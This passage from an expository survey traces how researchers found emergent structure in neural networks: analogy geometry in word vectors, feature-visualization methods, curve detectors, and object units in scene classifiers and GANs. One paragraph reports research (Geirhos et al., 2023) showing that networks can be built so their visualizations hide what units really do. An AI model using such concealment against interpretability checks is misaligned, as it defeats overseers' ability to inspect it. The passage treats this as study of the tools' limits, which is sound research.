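Taking the logarithm of $M$ removes all products of attributes, which can break analogies. The eigenvectors of $M$ itself include the product of royal and female, which is +1 for "queen" and "man" and −1 for "king" and "woman". On that coordinate, king − man + woman equals −3, while "queen" is at +1. Embeddings made from $M$ can therefore lose their analogies as they gain dimensions and start to include such products.

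### Does real text behave this way?

The model unrealistically assumes that every combination of attributes has a word and that no word, unlike "bank", has two meanings. Korchinski and colleagues tested how much the result depends on such assumptions. In a model with twelve attributes, and hence 4,096 possible words, they deleted 85% of the vocabulary at random, which removes more than 97% of the table, and added noise to the rest. Analogies still worked very well, because each attribute affects every cell. Its eigenvalue therefore grows in proportion to the number of words, while the effect of random noise grows only with the square root of that number. They also analyzed a version in which an attribute can be neutral, as royalty presumably is for "bread", and found that the pattern needed for analogies remained.

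They then built embeddings directly from Wikipedia's co-occurrence counts for a vocabulary of 10,000 words, without a neural network, and ran the Google test on them. As the model predicts, accuracy rose as they kept more eigenvectors, and it was higher with the logarithm of $M$ than with $M$ itself.

The vectors get their gender direction from how often each word appears near many other words, such as "her" or "beard", and hardly depend on "king" appearing near "queen" or "man" near "woman". In 2020, Hsiao-Yu Chiang, Jose Camacho-Collados and Zachary Pardos found that analogies survive when the passages where such pairs appear together are removed from the training text. Korchinski and colleagues did the same with the Wikipedia table, blanking every cell that joins the two halves of a pair, and accuracy hardly fell. In the twelve-attribute model, the pairs for one relation fill only 4,096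 of nearly 17 million cells.

This result counts against csPMI as the cause of the parallelograms, because csPMI is calculated from the cells that the experiment blanks. It may also explain why "nurse" lies near the female words despite all the mentions of male nurses, since one cell has little effect if the rest of the row associates the word with women.

Exact parallelograms exist only in the noiseless model, and the offsets that Fournier and colleagues measured in real vectors were only loosely parallel. The model assumes that attributes such as being royal and being plural are independent, but real attributes are not, and the model gives no estimate of how much of the departure from exact parallelograms comes from this and how much from noise. It explains why offsets share any direction at all better than it describes real vectors.

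### How training gets there

Levy and Goldberg's proof describes vectors long enough to reproduce the whole table. In 2025, Dhruva Karkada and colleagues worked out what shorter ones learn, using a simplified, quadratic version of word2vec's objective. As Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, summarise the result, such vectors take on the top eigenvectors of

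$$M^{*}(i,j) = \frac{P(i,j)-P(i)P(j)}{\tfrac12\left(P(i,j)+P(i)P(j)\right)},$$

which is close to PMI. For "king" and "queen" in the example above it is 0.246, against a PMI of 0.247. It also behaves better for pairs that never meet, where PMI falls to minus infinity and $M^{*}$ stops at −2. Training on this objective thus picks out the same kind of patterns that one would get by computing eigenvectors from the counts.

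The first word analogies came from a recurrent network trained to predict the next word, a task that neither result covers. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, derived a similar result for that task. Their analysis uses a table that records only whether a given word ever follows a given context in the training text. The strongest patterns in the table shape the vectors and are learned first. In a toy dataset of sentences about organisms, the first pattern separated plants from animals, and the second separated mammals from other animals. The theory assumes that each context's vector can take any value, but a real network's hidden layer restricts those values. The theory therefore describes the vectors that the training objective favours, which a particular network may not learn.

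None of this says how parallel the offsets should be at a given moment. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, solved that problem exactly for a small linear network that sees objects with two attributes, shape and colour. They measured the cosine $\alpha$ between the square–circle offset for red objects and the same offset for blue ones. At the end of training,

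$$\alpha = \frac{1-\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}{1+\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}.$$

Here $\nu$ compares the part of the data that depends on the particular combination of shape and colour with the part that depends on shape alone, for the inputs ($\nu_x$) and the desired outputs ($\nu_y$). If every kind of object has its own input unit, as words do, then $\nu_x$ is 1. With $\nu_y$ at 0.04, the offsets among the desired outputs have a cosine of 0.92, but those in the hidden layer end at only 0.67. The hidden offsets become perfectly parallel only if the inputs or the desired outputs have no part that depends on the combination. In a deep image network that Yang and colleagues trained, the cosine rose, fell, and then levelled off well below 1. Their linear network is not word2vec, but its behaviour makes imperfect parallels in real word vectors much less surprising.

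### Months in a circle

Some words differ by degree rather than by having or lacking an attribute. January, for example, is close to February and far from July, and it follows December, so the months form a cycle. Karkada and colleagues found that how often two months appear together depends, to a good approximation, only on the interval between them, so January and February appear together about as often as November and December.

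A table with this symmetry has sines and cosines as its eigenvectors. If the months have numbers $m$ from 0 to 11, the strongest pair of patterns is

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi m}{12},\ \sin\frac{2\pi m}{12}\right),$$

which places the months at equal steps around a circle. Weaker pairs go round two or more times a year. Historical years do not wrap around, so they form a curve with two ends, and the faster waves add ripples to it. A linear probe can read the year from these waves, more precisely with each one it includes.

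Karkada and colleagues compared the predicted curves with Wikipedia word vectors and with the internal representations of large language models, and both matched closely. The shapes also remained when they removed every sentence in which two months appear together. As with gender, many other words carry the information, since the use of words for weather, holidays and harvests varies with the time of year.

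In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) obtained the circle of months again from a Wikipedia sample of only 17 million words. Consecutive months were typically 31 degrees apart, against a predicted 30. They extended the theory to other symmetries, including those of musical chords. In 371 Bach chorales, how often chords occurred near each other predicted the arrangement of the chord vectors with an average cosine of 0.98. Large language models also represent stars and other celestial objects by their position in the sky, and in five of seven models the patterns matched the theory's predictions for points on a sphere. Word vectors from four astronomy books showed the same structure more faintly.

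The theorems apply to word embeddings, so the evidence for large language models is only that the shapes of their representations match the predicted ones. A plausible explanation for the match is that language models learn the statistics of word pairs early in training and build on them. Several studies cited by Karkada and colleagues support this.

### Derivable, but derived late

Most of the ideas needed to predict the parallelograms existed well before 2013. PMI dates from 1990. Korchinski and colleagues note that David Rumelhart, who later co-wrote the back-propagation paper, and Adele Abrahamson mentioned the geometry of binary attributes in a 1973 paper on analogical reasoning. Someone with a large text could have computed the strongest patterns in its PMI table and listed fairly accurately what word2vec would learn. Instead, Mikolov's group came across the offsets in a trained network,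 Levy and Goldberg showed the link to PMI a year later, and the attribute model came only in 2025. Researchers also saw the circles of months in language models before anyone explained them.

Researchers have since begun to predict some of this structure before observing it. Karkada and colleagues predicted the looping curves that historical years should trace when plotted on any two of the main patterns, and how quickly a probe's error should fall as it uses more of those patterns, and then confirmed both. So for word vectors at least, the structure followed from the text and the training objective, and was "unplanned" only in the sense that the designers didn't know it would form.

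The theory predicts the shape that an attribute will take in the vectors, but the text determines which attributes are strong enough to appear. To find out which ones do, researchers still have to compute the patterns and interpret them by eye, much as Hinton did with the six units of his family-tree network.

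## Pictures of what image-network units respond to

A hidden unit in an image network is harder to interpret than a word vector, which belongs to a known word and can be compared with the words near it. The unit has no label, and above the first layer its weights connect it only to other unlabelled units. From 2009 onwards, researchers developed ways to make pictures of what a unit responds to. These pictures revealed some of the best-known unplanned structure in neural networks, though later tests showed that they can mislead.

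Most of these networks were convolutional. A unit in a convolutional network receives input from only a small patch of the layer below, and it shares its weights with a grid of units that covers every position in the image. The shared weights are called a filter, and the grid of activations is called a feature map, or channel. All the units in a channel respond to the same pattern in different places, so researchers often treat the channel as a single unit. Each layer sets negative activations to zero, a step called rectification. Some layers also apply max pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in each small block.

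The usual training task was to classify photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes and more than a million training images. The objective scored only the probability the network gave to the correct class and had no term for detecting edges, eyes or wheels.

### Running an activation backwards

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to know which parts of a photograph had produced a given activation. Their tool was the deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, which runs a trained network in reverse. They passed a photograph through an eight-layer ImageNet network, chose one activation and set all the others in its layer to zero. They then repeated three steps, layer by layer, until they reached the pixels:

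1. Unpooling puts each activation back where it came from. Max pooling discards that position, so the deconvnet records it on the way up in a variable called a switch. If a block contained 1, 5, 0 and 2, the 5 returns to its old place and the other three places get zero.
2. Rectification sets negative values to zero, because the activations in the original network are never negative.
3. Filtering uses the original filters in transposed form. On the way up, a filter turns a patch into one number. On the way down, that number multiplies the filter, and the overlapping copies add up to an image.

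The result looks like a fragment of the photograph in which the structures that contributed most to the activation stand out. For each feature map, Zeiler and Fergus showed reconstructions from the nine strongest activations beside the image patches that caused them. In one case the nine patches seemed to have little in common, but the reconstructions showed that the feature map was responding to grass in the background.

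The pictures also showed a hierarchy, with units in later layers responding to more complex features. Units in the second layer responded to corners and to combinations of edge and colour, and those in the third to textures, such as mesh, and to text. Some units in the fourth layer responded to dog faces or birds' legs, and some in the fifth to whole objects, such as keyboards, in varying poses. Some progression from simple to complex is likely in any layered network, because each layer can only combine what the layer below provides, but the design did not specify particular features such as birds' legs.

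Zeiler and Fergus checked the pictures by sliding a grey square across photographs. When the square covered the structure shown in a feature map's reconstruction, that map's activation dropped sharply. The same experiment showed that the most active feature map doesn't always matter most for the predicted class. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map in the fifth layer responded to lettering on the car, but the predicted class depended most on the wheel.

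They also tested whether the network had learned that different dogs have corresponding parts, which no component was designed to represent. They covered the same part of the face in five photographs of dogs and recorded which activations in a layer rose and which fell. In the fifth layer, the mismatch between dogs was 0.067 for the right eye, 0.069 for the left eye and 0.079 for the nose, compared with 0.107 for randomly chosen regions. By the seventh layer, the mismatch was almost the same for facial parts and random regions. Five photographs are a small sample, but the fifth-layer result suggests that the network encoded an eye similarly across dogs.

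### Using the pictures to improve a network

Zeiler and Fergus also used the pictures to examine AlexNet, the network by Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues that had won the 2012 ImageNet competition by a wide margin. Its first-layer filters covered very fine and very coarse patterns but little in between. The second layer contained artefacts, which Zeiler and Fergus attributed to the first-layer filters moving across the image four pixels at a time (a stride of 4).

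They reduced the first-layer filters from 11 × 11 pixels to 7 × 7 and the stride from 4 to 2. The pictures became cleaner, and the network became more accurate. Its top-5 error, the share of images whose correct class is not among the network's five best guesses, fell from 18.1% in their copy of AlexNet to 16.5%. The new network also had denser connections in its middle layers, so the first-layer changes may not explain the whole improvement. Still, they had used the pictures to find a specific fault that they could not have located from the error rate alone.

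### Changing the image to raise the activation

A deconvnet needs a photograph to start from. Activation maximisation instead creates an image from scratch. It computes derivatives as training does, but uses them to change the image while keeping the weights fixed.

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced the method. For a unit with activation $a(x)$, they looked for

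$$x^* = \arg\max_{\lVert x\rVert=\rho} a(x),$$

where $\rho$ fixes the overall size of the input, since otherwise the activation could often be raised simply by increasing the contrast. They started from random pixels and repeatedly moved the image a small step in the direction that raised the activation,

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial x},$$

rescaling it to length $\rho$ after each step.

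The networks were small and had learned, without class labels, from handwritten digits or tiny patches of natural images. Nine random starts usually led to roughly the same pattern, which surprised the researchers because a unit in the third layer could easily have had many unrelated maxima. Each pattern also mainly activated the unit it was made for.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the method to an ImageNet classifier. They maximised the score $S_c$ for a class $c$, minus a penalty on large pixel values:

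$$\arg\max_I\; S_c(I) - \lambda\lVert I\rVert_2^2.$$

They used the raw score because the network's final step turns the scores for all classes into probabilities that add up to 1. An image can therefore make "goose" more probable just by lowering the scores of other classes, without looking more like a goose.

Simonyan and colleagues also showed that the deconvnet is closely related to this method. The deconvnet reverses a convolution by applying the transposed filters, which is also how back-propagation computes the convolution's derivative, and its switches do the same job as the derivative of max pooling. The two procedures differ only at the rectifier, where back-propagation passes a signal down if the rectifier's original input was positive, while the deconvnet passes it down if the signal itself is positive. So a deconvnet picture is roughly a map of the changes to a photograph that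 would raise the chosen activation.

### Why the first images were mostly noise

On large networks, plain gradient ascent mostly produces speckle that people can't recognise, even though it activates the unit strongly. A small change $v$ to the image changes the activation by approximately

$$a(x+v) - a(x) \approx \sum_p g_p v_p,$$

where $g_p$ is the derivative with respect to pixel value $p$. If every $v_p$ has size $\varepsilon$ and the same sign as $g_p$, the activation rises by $\varepsilon\sum_p |g_p|$. A colour image of 227 × 227 pixels has 154,587 such values, so changes too small to see can add up to a very large effect. Nothing in the formula favours changes that together form an object.

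*Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) offers one hypothesis for why the speckle is so fine. In the first layer of the networks it studied, the five edge detectors for the coarsest patterns had an average activation of 90, while the five for the finest patterns averaged only 5.4. For the fine detectors to influence the second layer as much as the coarse ones, their connections to it would need larger weights. Those weights would amplify fine detail when the derivative is passed back to the pixels.

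*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) points to another cause. Pooling, and filters that move several pixels at a time, create checkerboard patterns in the derivative. Both explanations could be true, and neither paper claims to have settled the matter.

### Constraints that make the images readable

Yosinski and colleagues added a correction after each step:

$$x \leftarrow r_\theta\!\left(x + \eta\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial x}\right).$$

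The function $r_\theta$ makes the image slightly more natural. They tried four versions:

- shrinking all pixel values a little, which prevents a few extreme pixels from dominating
- blurring the image, which removes fine speckle
- setting the faintest pixels to zero
- setting to zero the pixels that contribute least to the activation

Each method helped on its own, but combinations worked better. The researchers generated 300 random combinations, looked at the results and kept four. The best single setting used only very slight shrinkage and a blur every fourth step.

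Blurring also removes real edges. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert mostly relied on two other techniques. The first was to shift, resize and rotate the image slightly at random before each step. Speckle that raises the activation only in one exact alignment then stops working, while a recognisable shape still raises it. Their standard recipe used 2,560 steps. Before each one, they shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, resized it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, and then shifted it again by a smaller amount.

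The second technique was to optimise wave patterns instead of pixels. Any image is a sum of waves of different frequencies $f$, each with a coefficient $c_f$. If $c_f = s_f z_f$ and the program adjusts $z_f$, plain gradient ascent changes the coefficient by

$$\Delta c_f = \eta\, s_f^2\, \frac{\partial a}{\partial c_f}.$$

With $s_f = 1/f$, for example, a pattern ten times as fine grows 100 times more slowly for the same derivative. Fine detail can still form, but only if the derivative keeps pointing towards it. They made a similar correction for colours, which also tend to vary together in photographs.

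A stronger constraint is to have a second network, trained on real photographs, generate the image. This gives the most realistic pictures, but it is hard to know which details come from the unit under study and which from the generator. This matters a great deal in a search for unplanned structure, because the researcher may have introduced the structure by using the generator. Blurring and shifting carry much less risk of this, since they don't add learned details such as faces to the image.

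### Faces, text and dumbbells

Besides synthesizing images, Yosinski and colleagues built a program that showed every channel's activations live while a person moved in front of a webcam. Channel 151 in the fifth layer of their ImageNet network, which was nearly identical to AlexNet, responded to the faces of people, a cat and lions, across changes in size, pose and lighting. Other channels responded to text, which, like faces, is not one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

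They suggested that the network learns such concepts because they are useful partial evidence for the classes it is trained to name. This is plausible, since a cat's face is good evidence for a kind of cat, and many ImageNet photographs contain people. But they did not switch the channel off to see which classes the network then recognized less accurately, so the webcam tests are good evidence that the channel responds to faces but much weaker evidence about what the network uses it for.

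The synthetic images for some classes also had a coherent overall shape, and some of the beetles extended over more than 100 pixels. Training did not require this. A classifier only has to tell classes apart, so it might have recognised a jaguar by its spots and ignored the rest of the animal. In *Inceptionism*, a post on Google's research blog, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) also found it surprising that networks trained to distinguish images contain so much of the information needed to generate them.

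The same post contains a well-known example of a network learning the wrong thing. When Mordvintsev and colleagues generated images for the class "dumbbell", the images showed dumbbells with muscular arms attached. They suggested that the network may never have seen a dumbbell without someone holding it. The training objective rewards the use of anything that helps predict the label, and an arm is good evidence for a dumbbell if nearly every dumbbell in the training photographs appears with one.

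Synthetic images show this more clearly than photographs that score highly for "dumbbell" could. Those photographs would contain arms whether or not the arms affected the score, because dumbbell photographs usually do. In a synthetic image, an arm appears because it helped to raise the score, or at least because it resembles something that did. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert thought the main advantage of synthetic images was that they can separate the causes of an activation from things that merely accompany those causes.

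Mordvintsev and colleagues also started from an ordinary photograph and strengthened whatever a chosen layer had already detected. A cloud that slightly resembled a bird became more bird-like, which activated the bird-related units more strongly, until a detailed bird appeared. Their network had trained mostly on images of animals, so animals appeared everywhere. Google released the code as DeepDream, and Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) describes how it grew into a small art movement. DeepDream images are less useful as evidence than pictures of single units because they mix the responses of an entire layer.

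### How far the pictures can be trusted

*What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018), a survey of the field, called the subjectivity of interpreting these pictures a major limitation, because the people judging them are typically the inventors of the method. Yosinski and colleagues, for instance, chose their settings by eye and many of their published examples by hand.

One picture can also give too narrow an idea of what a unit responds to. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert described a unit whose synthetic image seemed to show the top of a dog's head, with eyes. They then generated several images at once, using an objective that favoured differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, but they shared the texture of fur. The photographs that activated the unit supported this broader reading, and included one of a spoon similar to dog fur in colour and texture.

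Photographs can mislead in the same way if a researcher looks only at the strongest examples. Yosinski and colleagues examined another channel for which the nine most activating photographs all showed dog faces. The live display showed that the channel also responded to flowers on a blanket, and the channel's synthetic images contained a hint of this.

Judy Borowski and colleagues tested in 2021 whether the pictures help people who did not make them. Participants saw reference images for a feature map and then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. With synthetic reference images, made by the method of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, they chose correctly 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They reached 92% with a simpler method, which used natural photographs that strongly activated the same feature map. The test slightly favours photographs because the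 new images were photographs too, but most people want an explanation of an image network to predict how its units respond to photographs.

In 2023, Robert Geirhos and colleagues built networks whose visualizations show arbitrary patterns unrelated to what the units do with ordinary photographs. Because gradient ascent passes through images quite unlike photographs, a small added circuit can tell the two kinds of image apart and route them differently. A unit then responds to one thing in photographs and to something else during optimization. The researchers also found that networks no one had tampered with process the synthetic images very differently from natural ones.

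The first result shows that a picture alone can't establish what a network responds to if its maker might want to hide it. The second is more relevant to the early findings, where nobody was trying to deceive anyone. The face-channel finding is fairly secure because the evidence includes live video and photographs. The dumbbell finding depends much more on synthetic images. The Google post did not report an obvious check, which is to add and remove arms in real photographs and see how the score changes.

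### Curve detectors

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI made the most thorough attempt to establish what particular units do, spending thousands of hours studying individual units of InceptionV1, an ImageNet classifier also known as GoogLeNet. In *Zoom In* (2020), they put forward three deliberately bold claims: networks are built from understandable features, weights join these features into understandable circuits, and similar features and circuits form in different networks.

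Their main example was a family of units in an early layer that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each unit responds most strongly to a different orientation. The companion article *Curve Detectors* (2020) emphasised how odd it is that such units exist, since the network's only task was to sort photographs into classes that have little to do with curves.

Synthetic images generated to maximise the activation of these units reliably show curves. Olah and colleagues argued that this establishes a causal link, because everything in such an image is there to raise the activation. Later work by Geirhos and colleagues limits that argument to the synthetic images themselves. But it was one of seven arguments, and the other six do not depend on activation maximisation.

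Several of them use inputs that the researchers chose. For a unit called 3b:379, Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images, without seeing the activations. Strong activations matched the curve labels well. But strong activations are rare, and the unit responds weakly to many other images, so the researchers weighted each level of activation by its size as well as its frequency. By that measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's output.

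The researchers attributed the large remainder to noise and to faint curves that Cammarata had missed. They supported the second explanation with pictures of what had activated the unit in each image. Those pictures also come from feature visualization, so they are not an independent check.

Drawings provided a cleaner test because the researchers could control every property. Simple drawn curves raised the activation of curve detectors by up to 24 standard deviations above the average for ordinary images. As a curve turned away from a detector's preferred orientation, that detector's response weakened and the next one in the family responded more strongly. Colour and brightness made little difference. One weakness of the detectors was that barely visible changes in a curve could shift their activation by several standard deviations.

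The remaining arguments come from the weights. Much of a curve detector's input comes from simpler curve detectors in the layer below. The connection between a simpler detector and a later one with the same orientation is a 5 × 5 grid of weights, with the strong positive weights lying along the curve. The later detector therefore responds to short arcs arranged along a longer one. In the next layer, units for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature take input from the curve detectors as one would expect. This is better evidence that the network uses the curve detectors than any picture could provide.

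In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) worked out the algorithm from the weights and rebuilt it as an artificial network. According to Olah and colleagues, hand-set weights reproduced much of the original units' behaviour. This is strong evidence that the *Curve Circuits* team had understood the main mechanism, though they could not explain the role of many smaller weights in the original network.

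Olah and colleagues reported curve detectors in every non-trivial vision network they had examined carefully, which makes the units less likely to be an accident of one training run. Curve detectors are also less surprising because, as *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) pointed out, biologists had already found them in animals' visual cortex, and it is easy to guess why a vision system would need them.

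The units described in that article are a better example of unexpected structure. They respond when one side of a patch contains fine detail and the other side is smooth. The researchers were puzzled by them at first, then realised that this contrast often marks the edge of an object in front of a blurred background.

Many other units in InceptionV1 were hard to explain this way, including some that respond to several unrelated things. Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders, a newer tool for finding meaningful combinations of units, to the network's early layers. At least some of the units that had seemed uninterpretable helped represent interpretable features, so pictures of individual units had shown only part of the structure.

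## Object detectors inside scene classifiers

Units that respond to whole objects are harder to explain than curve detectors, at least when the network was trained without object labels. Researchers have found such units in several kinds of network but disagree about whether they should be called "object detectors".

### Faces and cats from unlabelled video

In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (2011), Le, Ranzato and colleagues trained a nine-layer network on single, unlabeled frames from 10 million YouTube videos. The network had a billion weights, over ten times as many as other large networks of the time, and training took three days on 1,000 machines. The objective measured how well each stage of the network could rebuild its own input from its activations, with a penalty that encouraged similar features to group together.

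The researchers were looking for a face unit. Some neuroscientists had suggested that the brain contains "grandmother neurons", cells that respond only to one kind of thing, and Le and colleagues wanted to know whether unlabelled pictures were enough to produce something similar. They tested every unit on 37,000 pictures, of which 13,026 showed faces, and recorded its best accuracy over 20 thresholds. They then made similar tests for cat faces and human bodies. The percentages correct were:

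| | Always answering "no" | Best unit before training | Best of 100,000 image templates | Best unit after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 64.8 | 67.0 | 74.0 | 81.7 |
| Human bodies | 64.8 | 66.5 | 68.1 | 76.7 |
| Cat faces | 64.8 | 66.0 | 67.8 | 74.8 |

The face unit's 81.7% is less impressive given that a program that never reports a face would score 64.8%. Choosing the best unit on the test pictures also inflates the score a little, but the untrained network's best unit was chosen the same way and reached only 67.0%.

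Le and colleagues also removed every training frame in which a standard program found a face, then retrained the network. The best unit's accuracy fell to 72.5%, slightly below that of the best template, so most of the unit's advantage came from the faces in the videos. They did not switch the unit off, so the experiment does not show what the network used it for.

### One architecture, two training sets

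*Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) compared two networks with the AlexNet architecture. One trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 object categories, and the other on 2.4 million photographs in 205 scene categories, such as bedroom and art gallery, with no labels for the objects in them. The object network named the right category 57.4% of the time and the scene network 50.0%.

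The study used scenes because their parts are easier to specify than those of an object. An object classifier might divide a face in many arbitrary ways and still recognise it, whereas a bedroom has obvious parts, such as a bed and a lamp. But a scene classifier could also rely on textures or overall layout, so it was unclear whether it would represent objects at all.

"Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs" first examines which parts of a photograph a scene network needs to classify it correctly. The procedure started with a correctly classified photograph and repeatedly removed the region whose loss lowered the correct scene's score the least, until the network gave the wrong answer. In one version, the regions were objects that people had outlined by hand. The stripped-down bedrooms still contained the bed in 87% of cases, but a wall in only 28% and a window in 21%. Bookstores kept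 a bookcase in 96% of cases. This suggests that the network relied on objects, but not that any single unit represented them.

To study single units, Zhou and colleagues needed to know which part of a picture each one responded to. A unit in the last pooling layer is connected to a square of the picture 195 pixels wide, its theoretical receptive field. To measure the area that affected a unit in practice, they took the photographs that activated it most strongly and made about 5,000 copies of each, covering a different place in each copy with an 11-by-11 patch of random pixels. If covering a place changed the activation a lot, that place was important to the unit. They then centred the resulting maps on the unit's most active position and averaged them. The areas measured this way were typically only 72 pixels wide for this layer.

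They could then cut out the relevant part of each photograph and ask crowd workers what the cut-outs had in common. For each unit, a worker saw the 60 cut-outs that activated it most strongly, described the shared concept in their own words and marked the pictures that did not fit. The worker also classified the concept on a six-level scale from simple elements and colours up to whole scenes. The researchers mixed in three pictures that did not activate the unit as a check for careless workers. A unit's precision was the share of pictures that fitted the description. When Zhou and colleagues compared the kinds of concept in the two networks, they included only units with a precision above 75%, which was about 60% of the units in each layer.

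### Which objects the network learned

Of the 256 units in the scene network's last pooling layer, 141 detected objects, including 15 for buildings, nine for people and six for lamps. Different lamp units responded most strongly to different types of lamp. The scene network had more object units than the network trained on object labels, which had more units for object parts. Zhou and colleagues could not say whether the other 115 units in the scene network had failed to learn anything clear or represented scenes in another way, such as by texture.

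To explain why some objects had units and others did not, the researchers used 8,220 photographs from the same 205 scene categories, in which people had labelled the objects. The number of units for an object had a correlation of 0.54 with how often the object appeared, and 0.84 with the number of scene categories for which it was the most informative object for recognition.

The higher correlation may result from how the network is trained, since training adjusts a hidden unit only according to its effect on the scene label. An object that is equally common in every kind of scene doesn't help tell them apart, so there is little pressure to represent it, however often it appears. But frequency and usefulness are related, since a very rare object can't help much, and a correlation can't rule out other explanations. A stronger test would be to train a network on the same photographs grouped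 into different scene categories and see whether it developed units for different objects.

### Scoring units automatically

Crowd workers are slow, and they judge only a unit's strongest responses. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced them with a large set of pictures called Broden, in which people had already labelled about 1,200 concepts, mostly pixel by pixel. For each unit $k$, they found the threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all pictures. They enlarged the unit's activation map to the size of the picture and marked the area above the threshold, $M_k(x)$. They then compared it with the area that people had labelled as concept $c$, $L_c(x)$:

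$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}.$$

This score, called intersection over union, is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. A unit counted as a detector if its score was above 0.04.

This threshold is low. Suppose a unit marks 1,000 pixels, lamps cover 1,500, and they overlap on 100. The score is 100/2,400, or 0.042, so the unit counts as a lamp detector even though nine-tenths of what it marks is not lamp. But very high scores are impossible for many concepts. A unit marks only about 0.5% of the total area, so for a concept that covers 5% of it, even a unit that marked nothing else would score only about 0.1. Bau and colleagues found that changing the threshold changed the number of detectors in each network but not how the networks ranked. The score is therefore better evidence of how networks compare than of what a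 particular unit does.

People accepted 71% of the automatic labels in the last convolutional layer of a scene network, compared with 91% of labels written by other people. Scene training again produced more kinds of detector than object training did, which supported the main finding of 2014. Bau and colleagues also examined AlexNet networks trained without human labels, on tasks such as solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs, and found many texture units but few object units. A network that learned to colour black-and-white photographs had almost no units for colours, which it never received as input. Random mixtures of a layer's units matched far fewer concepts than the units themselves.

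### Removing units from classifiers

A high overlap score does not show that a network uses the unit. Early ablation experiments suggested that selective units might not matter much. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), Morcos, Barrett and colleagues measured how selective a unit is for a class $A$ by

$$\frac{\mu_A-\mu_{\neg A}}{\mu_A+\mu_{\neg A}},$$

where $\mu_A$ is the unit's average activation on pictures of that class and $\mu_{\neg A}$ is its average on all other pictures. This selectivity was a poor guide to how much accuracy fell when they removed a unit. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the correlation between selectivity and importance was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less.

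Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, argued that average accuracy hides the effect of removing a single unit. They removed a unit that responded to beds from a network trained on 365 scene categories. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on bedrooms fell by 15 points and on youth hostels by 23. A loss of 23 points in one category out of 365 lowers the average by 0.06 points. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall category by 50 points. A unit's selectivity did predict the largest loss its removal caused in any single category, so the two sets of results are compatible.

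Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, extended this to groups of units in VGG-16, a larger scene classifier. They ranked the 512 units of the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one damaged the recognition of a given scene. For ski resorts, the top four matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. Their measure was how well the network could tell ski resorts from all other scenes, with 50% for guessing:

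| Units left in the layer | Ski-resort accuracy | Accuracy over all 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the top 4 | 64.0% | not given |
| All but the top 20 | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the top 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The pattern was similar for the other scenes. Removing a scene's top 20 units lowered its accuracy to 53.0% on average. This is good evidence that the network relies on a small group of units for each scene, especially since Bau and colleagues chose the groups using training pictures and tested them on new ones. It is weaker evidence that each unit's label is accurate. A unit that responded to any bright white surface might be labelled "snow" and be as useful for recognising ski resorts as a unit that responded only to snow.

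Ablation also can't show that a network had to learn selective units. Leavitt and Morcos pointed out this limitation in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) and instead added a term to the training objective that penalised class selectivity. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) summarises the result as showing that networks do not need to learn class selectivity and that learning it sometimes makes them worse. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) later found that class selectivity does matter early in training.

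These results apply only indirectly to the bed unit, because class selectivity in a scene network means selectivity for a scene. A unit that detects beds helps the network recognize bedrooms, youth hostels and hotel rooms, so it can be selective for beds without being very selective for any one scene.

### Trees and doors in image generators

Object units also appear in networks that generate images. A generative adversarial network (GAN) contains a generator that turns random numbers into an image and a second network that tries to tell such images from real photographs. Training, which needs no labels, pushes the generator to make images that the second network can't distinguish from real ones.

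Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, looked for units whose activation maps matched objects in the generated image. A generator is well suited to causal tests because its units act before the picture exists, so an experimenter can change them and look at the result. For a set of units $U$ and an object $c$, the researchers defined the average causal effect as

$$\delta_{U\to c}=\mathbb{E}[s_c(x_i)]-\mathbb{E}[s_c(x_a)],$$

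where $x_i$ is the image with the units forced on, $x_a$ is the image with them forced to zero, and $s_c$ records where the object appears. A separate network, trained to label objects in photographs, located the objects.

In 2020, Bau and colleagues reported an experiment on a generator of church scenes in which they switched off the 20 units, out of 512 in one layer, that best matched trees. This removed 53.3% of the tree pixels across 10,000 images. The buildings stayed, and walls and windows appeared where the trees had been. The researchers concluded that the generator computes details of a building even when a tree hides them. But the later layers may fill in the wall only once the tree is gone, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

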